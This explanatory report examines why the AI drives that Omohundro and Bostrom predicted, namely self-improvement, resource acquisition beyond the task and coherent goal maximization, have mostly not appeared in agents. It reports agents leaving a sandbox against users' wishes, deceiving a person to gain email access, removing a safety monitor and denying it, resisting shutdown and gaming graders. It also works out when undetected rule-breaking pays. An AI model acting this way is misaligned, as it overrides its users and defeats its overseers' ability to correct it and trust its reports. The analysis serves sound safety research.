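# Predicted AI drives that have mostly not appeared: self-improvement, acquisition beyond the task, and coherent goal maximization

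## What was predicted, and what would count as seeing it

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable, goal-seeking systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. A convergent drive is one of these shared instrumental goals, and the usual example is gathering money and computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present form, Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed in February 2008) and Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Writers on AI risk have used it ever since to explain how a system with a harmless-looking goal could do great harm.

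AI agents are language models that run in a loop with tools so they can take many actions towards an assigned task. They now do long and difficult work but seldom show these drives in the predicted form, although in some incidents in 2026, agents took access and resources that nobody had given them. How much the absence of the predicted drives counts against the hypothesis depends on exactly what the two writers predicted and what would count as seeing it.

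### From a goal to a drive

Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to share certain tendencies. They would model their own operation and improve themselves. They would clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that choosing well means seeking the highest expected number. They would protect that function from change and themselves from harm, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A system may therefore lack a drive because its makers have counteracted it.

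Omohundro's standard example was a chess robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of a lecture he gave to AI researchers in March 2008, starts by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, finding a better search algorithm once improves its play in every later game, so rewriting its own software is one of the most valuable actions it can take. Omohundro argued that if the robot's operators blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve.

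The robot also has a reason to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out that it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. A goal that is only about chess doesn't rule out theft, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If the goal is to win as many games as possible, no amount of resources is enough. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a conditional (if more resources help you play better chess, try to get more resources) and applies the same logic to companies, insect hives and bacteria. Omohundro allowed exceptions for what he called perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

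The prediction about utility functions builds on the one about self-improvement. A system that edits itself might alter its goal by accident, so it has reason to state the goal explicitly first. If it cares about both chess and checkers, it also needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. Omohundro added that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources through a series of trades that each look attractive to it. He concluded that a self-improving system would remove its own inconsistencies, where this took few enough resources, until it behaved like the rational agent of economics. This end state is usually called coherence, meaning that the system's preferences are consistent enough for a single utility function to describe them all.

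Bostrom's version is more guarded. Certain things, he argued, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five:

- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals;
- cognitive enhancement;
- technological perfection, which means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs;
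- resource acquisition.

He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He said that people do not have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so serves many of their goals.

Bostrom did not include coherence in his list. He saw no general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, since an agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter loses little by keeping some. He also qualified the items he did include. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. His extreme example was the sea squirt, which settles on a rock and then digests part of its brain. An agent without an easy way to acquire resources may lose more than it gains by pursuing them. His boldest claims concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would gain enormously and lose little. A weak or closely supervised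 agent that gathers nothing extra is therefore consistent with what Bostrom wrote, but fits less well with Omohundro's broader statement.

A modest goal is not automatically safe on either account. Bostrom imagined a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, because each check would make success very slightly more probable. It would continue as long as using those resources didn't hinder its goal and no other action served the goal better.

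*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument about resources. Its agent acts in a universe of separate regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the final state of each region, and its resources at each step determine which actions it can take. An agent with extra resources can still carry out every plan it could without them, since it can leave the surplus unused, so its best available plan is at least as good as before. The extra resources have positive value whenever the best plan includes an action that requires them. The agent may therefore strip resources from a region whose state it doesn't care about, provided it gains more than it uses in doing so, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

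Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems are easy. The results depend mostly on the setup, in which the agent by definition picks the plan with the highest utility. The model establishes what a maximizer would do, but not whether a given way of building AI would produce one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also recalled a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the job. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis arrived in November 2026, and no machine seized resources in this way to produce it. One case is limited evidence, but it shows that a goal Minsky thought dangerous can be within reach of systems that don't behave as he feared.

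An agent also does not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that an agent may have several final goals, including respect for human wishes, and that what helps with one may harm another. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, therefore treat convergence as a conditional thesis that holds under some circumstances and needs evidence in each.

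This report covers three predictions from these lists. Spontaneous self-improvement means that a system improves its own abilities without being asked. The common practice of developers using AI to build better AI does not count. Acquisition beyond the task means gaining money, compute, access or influence that the assigned task does not need, or keeping such resources for later use. Pressure towards coherent utility maximization means that, as systems become more capable, their choices should look increasingly like the pursuit of one quantity. Self-preservation has a different record. Thorstad recounts that tests found some leading models resisting shutdown, although clearer instructions reduced the resistance and, in follow-up work, removed it.

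### How a current agent is made and run

Omohundro gave his chess robot a utility function, but nobody writes one into a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build these models.

In pre-training, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make errors less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any piece of text but isn't specialised for any particular task.

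Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human judges. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. Training uses the score to change the model's weights, but the finished model does not necessarily pursue the score in the way the chess robot pursues wins. It may have acquired a goal close to the one its developers intended, some other goal, or a large collection of habits that no single goal describes well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend.

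Developers make an agent by surrounding a model with software called scaffolding. The software gives the model a task in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file store or a command line. The model produces text, which can include a request for an action. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or cost. The agent often runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what it can affect.

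*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) illustrates the conditions agents work under. The agents in the study worked at a command line in sandboxes containing files, logs and company policies. One had to validate an audit report, and another had to submit a computing job before a deadline. Each task had a definite end state that a program could check. Once an agent reaches such a state, the software ordinarily stops running the model, and the work hasn't changed the model's weights. Anything the agent keeps for later must therefore be outside the model, in a file, an account or a running machine. One of the shortcuts in the study, for example, was to save hidden notes for future sessions. Because this kind of acquisition leaves traces, its absence is somewhat more informative than it would be if everything happened inside the network.

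### Ability and tendency

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as something a system can do and a propensity as something it tends to do. The hypothesis about drives concerns propensity. When researchers instruct a model to copy itself to another machine and it succeeds, they learn that it can. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress, they do not learn whether it would do so if it had ordinary alternatives and had been told not to.

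Capability and propensity also relate differently to success. In the standard model of test performance, the probability of success rises steadily with ability. For ability θ and task difficulty b, it is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that this shape is wrong for propensities, because too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. They multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and the resulting curve is high between a lower limit l and an upper limit u and falls on either side. Their examples include risk aversion, where an agent choosing between gambles does badly if it is either reckless or too cautious to act.

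The same is plausibly true of resource-seeking. A competent agent sometimes requests more resources, such as disk space, so the predicted drive would show up as acquiring more than the task calls for.

### Four tests for a drive

An observer who sees an agent acquire something, or improve itself, can put four tests to the behaviour before calling it a convergent drive.

For a behavior to count as evidence of one of these drives, nobody should have asked for it. If a model was told to obtain more computing power, the instruction explains why it did so. A vague instruction may also explain it, if a reasonable reader could interpret the instruction that way. Role-play raises a similar problem, because a model told to play a scheming machine may only be acting the part.

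To count as evidence of a drive to acquire resources, an agent's acquisition should exceed what its task needs. Every agent uses some resources, and one that breaks a rule to finish its task may not be seeking more than the task requires. Such rule-breaking can be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of a drive than acquiring a surplus.

The hardest condition to check is that the agent does it because it is useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that an action resembling a drive may come from ambiguous instructions or learned associations, and that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. To address this, they compare two versions of each task. The policy permits a shortcut in both, but the shortcut helps in only one. If agents take the useless shortcut as often as the useful one, usefulness does not explain the behavior. A positive result would still not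 reveal a final goal. Alparslan and colleagues make the same point about tests of written answers, where drive-like reasoning in the output does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

Finally, the behavior should recur across different goals, since convergence means that very different goals lead to the same behavior. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used seven tasks with a shared structure, from bookkeeping to customer support, partly so that one odd task could not determine the result. But a single model may show the same quirk of its training in every task, so the best evidence would come from several models with different training as well as several tasks.

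An invented case shows how the tests work together. A company gives an agent 40,000 scanned invoices and asks for a spreadsheet by Friday. The agent has one rented server and the login to the company's cloud account, and on Tuesday it rents a second server.

If the company told the agent to use whatever capacity the job required, the agent was following instructions when it rented the second server. If the company said nothing about capacity and the first server would have finished on Sunday, too late for the deadline, the agent rented the second to finish on time. The finance department may object, but the agent took only what the task needed. If the first server would have finished in time, on Wednesday, and the agent keeps the second one running after it delivers the spreadsheet, then it has surplus capacity that nobody requested.

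The extra server could still have an ordinary explanation. Guides to bulk processing may often start with two machines, and the agent may have copied that pattern and then failed to shut the second one down. The company could run the job again, this time offering a second server that cannot reach the invoices and will shut itself off on Friday. If the agent rents that one too, habit is the better explanation. If it rents only servers that it could use later, a drive becomes more likely. The company could then have the agent translate manuals and schedule deliveries, and try agents from other developers. If spare servers accumulated in all of these jobs, that would be very close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008. If an agent also used the spare capacity to train a better version of itself, that would bear out his prediction about self-improvement.

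Coherence requires a different kind of evidence because no single act can show it. Researchers have to collect many choices from one model, check how well a single utility function fits them, and compare the fit between weaker and stronger models.

Clear cases may be rare because the systems are not yet capable enough, because training produces bounded and obliging assistants, or because the original argument was flawed. If the systems lack capability, the drives should strengthen as models improve. If training holds the drives back, they should appear where that training is weak. If the argument was flawed, neither need happen. To tell these explanations apart, it could help to know whether agents already acquire more than their tasks need, whether the changes they make to time limits, rewards and sandboxes are early signs of the drives, and whether models try to improve themselves or grow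 more coherent. It could also help to know why agents stop at the end of a task, what assistant training suppresses, and whether current deployments give models a real chance to act on the drives.

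## First explanation: the systems are not yet capable enough

The simplest explanation for the missing drives is that nobody has yet built the kind of system the argument was about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have long defended the argument, never expected much from early language models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they wrote that the AIs of early 2025 did not worry them, but that a later machine, smarter than humanity as a whole, did. The AIs of early 2025, they wrote, "still feel shallow, in some deep sense that's hard to describe", and could not form new long-term memories. They thought such shortcomings had kept AI from doing substantial scientific research.

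Their predictions about drives concern that later machine. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, they describe a superintelligence that wants faster computers, better software for itself and eventually the stars, almost regardless of what else it wants. They also expect nearly any intelligence with "a sufficiently sophisticated understanding" of its environment and its own place there to want to share the universe's resources with as few rivals as possible, even if nobody programs that in. Present-day agents may lack this understanding, and an agent that never considers what it could do with a second server has no reason to want one.

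Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that convergence "becomes truer" as an agent gets better at choosing effective means to its goal. Two very strong chess engines will probably solve a problem the same way, while two weak ones may each find an odd solution of their own. If that is right, weak agents might behave in scattered ways rather than show a faint version of the drive, and the common pattern would emerge as they improve.

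### When extra compute repays the effort

A system shows a drive to acquire resources only when it can recognize that more resources would help, can get them, and has a task long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort. Simple arithmetic can determine whether the last condition holds.

Suppose an agent can take three hours to get extra compute that doubles its speed. A task that would have taken T hours then takes 3 + T/2 hours in total. A two-hour task would take four hours, so the agent would finish sooner without the extra compute. A 27-hour task would take 16.5 hours, which saves 10.5. The break-even point is a six-hour task. More generally, if the compute takes c hours to get and multiplies speed by s, getting it saves time when T is greater than cs/(s − 1).

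On a task shorter than six hours, even a maximizer that wanted only to finish quickly would leave the compute alone, so we could infer nothing about its goals from its restraint. Early agents worked on tasks of a few minutes, so their good behaviour is very weak evidence against the original argument.

The threshold rises if the attempt might fail. If it succeeds with probability p and takes three hours either way, the threshold is 6/p hours, or twelve hours at even odds. On a 27-hour task, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 22%. A risk that someone notices and stops the agent would raise the threshold further.

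Acquiring resources can be worthwhile on shorter tasks if the agent keeps what it gains, as Omohundro's chess robot keeps a better search algorithm. An agent with four two-hour tasks ahead of it would need eight hours without extra compute and seven with it, including the time spent acquiring it, although that time exceeds the time saved on any single task. An agent that cares only about its current task must save at least as much time on that task as it spends acquiring the compute. Task length is therefore a fair guide to whether acquisition is worthwhile only for agents whose goals end with the task.

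### Have agents passed the threshold?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that, by METR's figures for November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

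Twenty-seven hours is well above the six-hour break-even point. At METR's doubling rate, the best public models would have passed six hours in about spring 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 27-hour figure could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62, which is still above the break-even point.

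METR, however, counts the hours a human would need, whereas the agent in the example saves its own hours. If an agent works ten times as fast as the expert, it finishes the 27-hour task in 2.7 hours. If it also acquires compute ten times as fast, the comparison still holds. But if the three hours are spent waiting for a person to approve an account, the agent will finish the task before the compute arrives.

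AI systems also seem to do much worse on ordinary work than on METR's checkable tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon below six hours for this kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap at 80% reliability. Extrapolating METR's trend to September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

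Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to score them. Acquiring compute in the outside world is rarely tidy. An agent may have to find a supplier, obtain payment and get the new machine to work with the old one, and a mistake at any stage wastes the effort. So an agent could be able to complete a long programming task but still be too unreliable for acquiring compute to be worth attempting.

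Recognizing that more resources would help may also be harder than it looks. METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether to stop work and gather resources takes similar judgment. On the other hand, it takes little insight to see that a second computer might speed up a job. The capability explanation could still be right, but it now depends more on limits in models' judgment and reliability than on limits in the length of tasks they can complete.

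### The claim that early forms are already visible

Some people who accept the original argument think the predicted drives are starting to appear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had gone outside its sandbox to publish a result. Its users had told it to report only on an internal channel, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI suspended access to the model and restored it after adding safeguards.

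Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the disclosures as an early form of instrumental convergence, in which the model sought whatever access it needed to finish its task, even against its users' evident wishes. He thought writers on AI risk had long predicted this, and he expected smarter models to find more ways past their restrictions. He also noted that the known escapes were mostly attempts to report finished work, but this only partly reassured him, because people would be less likely to hear about escapes with another purpose.

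The contrast with earlier models is the kind of evidence the capability explanation needs, because a stronger model continued after meeting the same obstacle that had stopped a weaker one. But OpenAI had also trained the newer model to keep going, so both ability and persistence had changed. The newer model took access in order to deliver its work, and nothing in the disclosure shows it gathering a surplus for later.

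Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training models on human ratings, gave a much starker warning in Toronto in November 2026. He saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He said the field had recently seen roughly what one would expect shortly before a disaster. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview a few days later, he estimated about a 10% risk of takeover within a year, and perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if nobody slows down.

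*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described one of the cases behind Christiano's alarm. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent deceived a person who was an obstacle to completing its challenge and gained access to their email account. This was serious misconduct, and it took some skill. But the agent was again acting to complete an assigned challenge, so the case is better evidence that agents will override people for a task than that they accumulate power beyond it.

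Christiano's explanation also differs from Omohundro's. He stressed that training rewards models for high scores, whether or not they have helped anyone, and that models are learning to game the grading. This would give a system a reason to interfere with whoever does the grading, even if it didn't begin as a consistent maximizer. The explanation leaves open whether the problem comes from greater ability or from what training rewarded.

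### What should happen as models improve

If the drives are missing because models lack the ability, acquisition beyond the task should become more common as models grow more capable and their tasks get longer. It should also look more similar across models, if Arbital's comparison with chess engines holds. Comparing models is an imperfect test, because models that differ in ability usually differ in training too.

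Researchers could get a cleaner result by giving a single model tasks of two, six and 27 hours, all with a deadline that makes speed valuable, and varying how long it takes to obtain a second server. Reducing that time from three hours to thirty minutes would lower the task length above which a second server saves time from six hours to one. An agent that acquires servers when they are useful should then start acquiring them on shorter tasks. To test for acquisition beyond what the task needs, the researchers could also offer capacity that would be useful only after the task was over. If the agent reliably completed long tasks and correctly identified extra capacity as quick to obtain, but never took it, lack of ability would be a poor explanation.

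Agents' mistakes provide another way to test this explanation. Agents misjudge many things, so an agent that regularly considered acquiring extra resources and decided against it should sometimes overestimate its chances and try. It should also sometimes mention the option in its written reasoning and dismiss it. A defender of the explanation can answer that today's agents are too weak to consider the option at all. But text about the uses of money and computing power is common in training data, so the defender then has to explain why an agent that can do a day's programming doesn't apply such a familiar idea to itself.

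### Can "not yet" excuse any absence?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think the whole approach cannot be refuted. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their target is the broader claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that current training methods will produce systems with alien motives. They argue that if a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, and none about the systems that come before it, no observation can count against it until it is too late. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day, often giving it new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against them.

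One reader of the essay replied that a structural argument can be sound before there is any direct evidence, and that some dangerous behaviour would appear only in very capable systems. Both points are true, but the years in which the predicted behaviour has mostly not appeared can still be evidence about whether the argument is right.

Under probability theory, if an incident would make a hypothesis more likely, its absence must make the hypothesis less likely, though perhaps only slightly. For example, someone might give even odds to the claim that sufficiently capable systems will have these drives, and expect a 20% chance of a clear case among today's agents if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Seeing a clear case should raise this person's confidence in the claim to 80%, while seeing none should lower it only to 46%. If the claim instead implied a 90% chance of a clear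 case by now, seeing none should lower their confidence to under 10%.

So "not yet" is a reasonable defence for people who expected little from systems at this level, but it is weak for anyone who expected the drives in almost any goal-seeking system. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly belong to the first group. But they also cite misbehaviour by current models, such as cheating on coding tasks, as support for their theory of alien motives, as Barnett and colleagues point out. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't treat good behaviour by such models as no evidence.

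The view is harder to test when it comes to very capable systems. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would hide its activities until people could no longer interfere. Combined with "not yet", this would explain the absence of visible drives at both extremes, since weak systems would be incapable of acting on them and strong ones would conceal what they do. Testing the view therefore requires a range in between, where agents can see the value of resources but still make mistakes in hiding their attempts to get them. Barnett and colleagues themselves expect AI to pass through intermediate stages when it can resist control in some circumstances but not others. If agents spend long enough in that range without showing the drives, the capability explanation should lose support.

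One of the limitations named in the 2025 book has changed, because AI now does substantial scientific work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The drives have still not appeared in their predicted form. The other limitation, the inability to form long-term memories, is harder to judge because agents can keep notes in files. Yudkowsky and Soares did not specify how much memory a system would need before it began to gather resources, so researchers don't yet have a threshold to test.

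## Second explanation: training produces bounded, obliging assistants

An agent may be able to gather resources without tending to do so. Omohundro allowed for this by accepting that an agent's makers could counteract the drives. His chess robot had a single goal and no restraints, whereas a language model learns from human writing and then from training that rewards it for being helpful and following instructions. On this explanation, the result is more like a competent employee than a chess robot, and the drives are missing because little in the process creates them and parts of it discourage them.

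### A character from human text

To predict the next line of a story, a model needs some representation of what the characters know and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on this fact. The three Anthropic researchers propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly deal with this character, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves. The researchers acknowledge that the idea is older than their essay, which names it and collects the evidence.

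Most people depicted in ordinary writing want many things in moderation. If this explanation is right, an agent with 40,000 invoices to process behaves roughly as a conscientious office worker would. The worker might ask for a second server, but would not usually keep it running for private use afterwards, or spend the night improving their bookkeeping so they could process more invoices in future years.

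Human text also contains tycoons, thieves and dictators, and many stories about AI taking over the world. In one test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from stories about AI. A model that imitates human text can therefore play greedy characters as well as modest ones, so its restraint has to come from which of them it plays.

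The theory also suggests a different cause for resource-seeking, if it did appear. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. An ambitious character might hoard servers whether or not they helped with its goal. This would be alarming, but it would not be a convergent drive.

### How post-training selects the character

Marks and colleagues suggest asking, of any training example, what sort of character would give this reply to this request. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, which they consider somewhat too strong, this amounts to updating probabilities on evidence:

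P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

Suppose a base model gives 90% probability to the Assistant being a modest clerk and 10% to its being an empire-builder. In each training example, the Assistant finishes a job and returns the access it borrowed. A clerk would do this 95% of the time and an empire-builder 50% of the time. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the clerk by 1.9, so ten examples raise them from 9:1 to about 5,500:1.

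The same calculation shows a weakness in this explanation. An empire-builder patient enough to return the access whenever someone might be checking would also return it 95% of the time, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1 however many examples there were. Good behaviour in training is therefore much stronger evidence against openly greedy characters than against careful ones.

The best evidence for the theory is that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior much more broadly than expected. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader change did not occur. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but writing it is consistent with an obliging character only if the user asked for it.

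Developers cannot train a model on every kind of resource it might acquire, so it matters whether the character traits it learns generalize. If they do, a model that has learned to respect people's files and budgets may also leave spare computers alone. But bad traits can evidently generalize too, after a fairly small amount of the wrong training.

Marks and colleagues also describe research that found a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to being an assistant. Pushing a model's activity the other way seemed to make it lose track of being an AI. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it appeared to represent helpful, professional human characters. One would expect this if post-training selects a character that already exists, although Marks and colleagues warn that the parts of a model inherited from pre-training may simply be the easiest to interpret.

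### Graders and written rules

Reinforcement learning can also discourage overreach directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that evaluators, usually other AI models, judge whether a model's actions are consistent with a written specification or constitution, and that training rewards the model accordingly. He calls this a core part of how developers make modern assistants.

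Such a grader could remove the incentive to acquire things without catching every violation. Suppose success at a task earns one point, and renting an unauthorised server raises the chance of success from 70% to 80%. The grader notices the server one time in four and deducts k points when it does. On average, renting the server gains 0.1 points and loses k/4, so not renting it scores higher whenever k is above 0.4.

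The training signal does have to measure the right thing. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* includes a cautionary example, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. The update made the model absurdly flattering, because people gave high ratings to replies that pleased them. Such ratings would penalise an agent for running up an unexpected bill, but not for keeping a spare server that nobody noticed.

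OpenAI did address such cases in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. It told models not to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating "compute, data, credentials, or other resources". A model could consider such things only so far as its instructions strictly required. The prohibited goals are close to a list of Omohundro's drives.

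A second rule covered long tasks. The agent and the user had to agree on which sub-goals it could pursue, what it could spend and when it had to stop and ask. Each agreement needed a time limit, after which the agent would stop until someone approved a new one. The agent needed explicit authorisation to acquire resources, create other agents or modify itself. If more resources would greatly improve the result, it had to say so and ask for approval. The agent with the invoices should therefore have asked before renting its second server, even with the deadline approaching.

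OpenAI has since revised the document and published a reorganised edition on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new edition puts faithfulness to human intent first, followed by harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. A new section requires models to support people's attempts to oversee, correct and shut them down, and a new note forbids getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. However, users can now explicitly override the rule about limiting side effects, which was previously fixed.

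The new edition also leaves more to a model's judgment. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't address. An agent trained this way could recognise that its user doesn't want a server they never asked for, or it could assume that the user would approve and set one up.

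Anthropic relies more on character. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, plays a crucial role in training. One of its requirements is that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026). This prohibits the worst outcome of a drive for power but is too broad to settle whether an agent may rent a server, so in ordinary work much depends on Claude having a considerate character. Mowshowitz sees the main contrast between the companies as OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising virtue.

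Neither method ensures that models behave as the documents describe. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. Constantin notes that a week before publishing it, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Separate tasks and limited drift

Two other features of training could restrain the drives without anyone intending it. Developers usually run reinforcement learning in episodes, each a single attempt at one task that is scored on its own. The next attempt normally starts in a fresh environment, so a server the agent kept after the previous attempt is gone.

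An agent with several short tasks ahead of it can save time overall by getting faster compute first. But a model trained on each task separately is never rewarded for gathering resources for later tasks, and doing so lowers its score if the score depends on speed.

But a habit that doesn't affect reward can survive training, so separate episodes would not reliably remove a tendency to hoard resources that a model had learned from human text. Separate episodes also discourage only saving resources for later episodes. Once a single episode is long enough for extra compute to be worth the effort of getting it, training will reward getting it unless the grader penalizes doing so.

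Developers can also limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from where it started. In a common method, training maximises the average score minus a penalty, β × D. Here D measures how much the model's outputs now differ from those of the starting model, which has usually already learned from examples of good assistant behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model produces output y, and r(y) is the score for that output, the best possible result of this training is

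p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model takes an extra server in one run out of 10,000, and such runs score one point more than the others. Training raises the rate to about seven in 10,000 with β at 0.5, and to 69% with β at 0.1. The penalty keeps rare behaviour rare only if it is large compared with the extra score the behaviour receives, and some published recipes for training models on checkable problems leave the penalty out.

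Post-trained models seem to stay fairly close to their base models in some respects. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the internal features researchers identified were specific to the post-trained model. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continues the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might.

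They also report an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promised to flip a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the user's side of the conversation. In one example, the model gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model typically gave each result about 50%. Post-training had evidently created a preference strong enough to affect the model's predictions about events, even when it was not writing the Assistant's replies.

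### Could hard tasks wear the character away?

Reinforcement learning can produce strong goal-seeking without any human character. Programs that began with random settings learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without training on any human games. As developers spend more on training models to complete long, difficult tasks, their models might become more like these programs and less like office workers. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) made an early version of this argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warning that systems trained like the leading models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, and could learn goals that conflict with human interests and carry over to new situations. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a related worry that training leaves models with a mix of inhuman drives that happened to earn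 high scores.

Pachocki accepts much of this. He writes that a model whose thinking looks aligned can learn, after enough training on very hard objectives, to change that thinking to whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

Hard tasks may do this because breaking a rule can greatly improve the chance of success. If success earns 1 point, an unauthorised server raises the chance of success from 5% to 60%, and the grader detects the server one time in four, the deduction has to exceed 2.2 points to discourage its use. A penalty that works well on easy tasks can therefore be much too small on tasks that are nearly impossible without breaking a rule.

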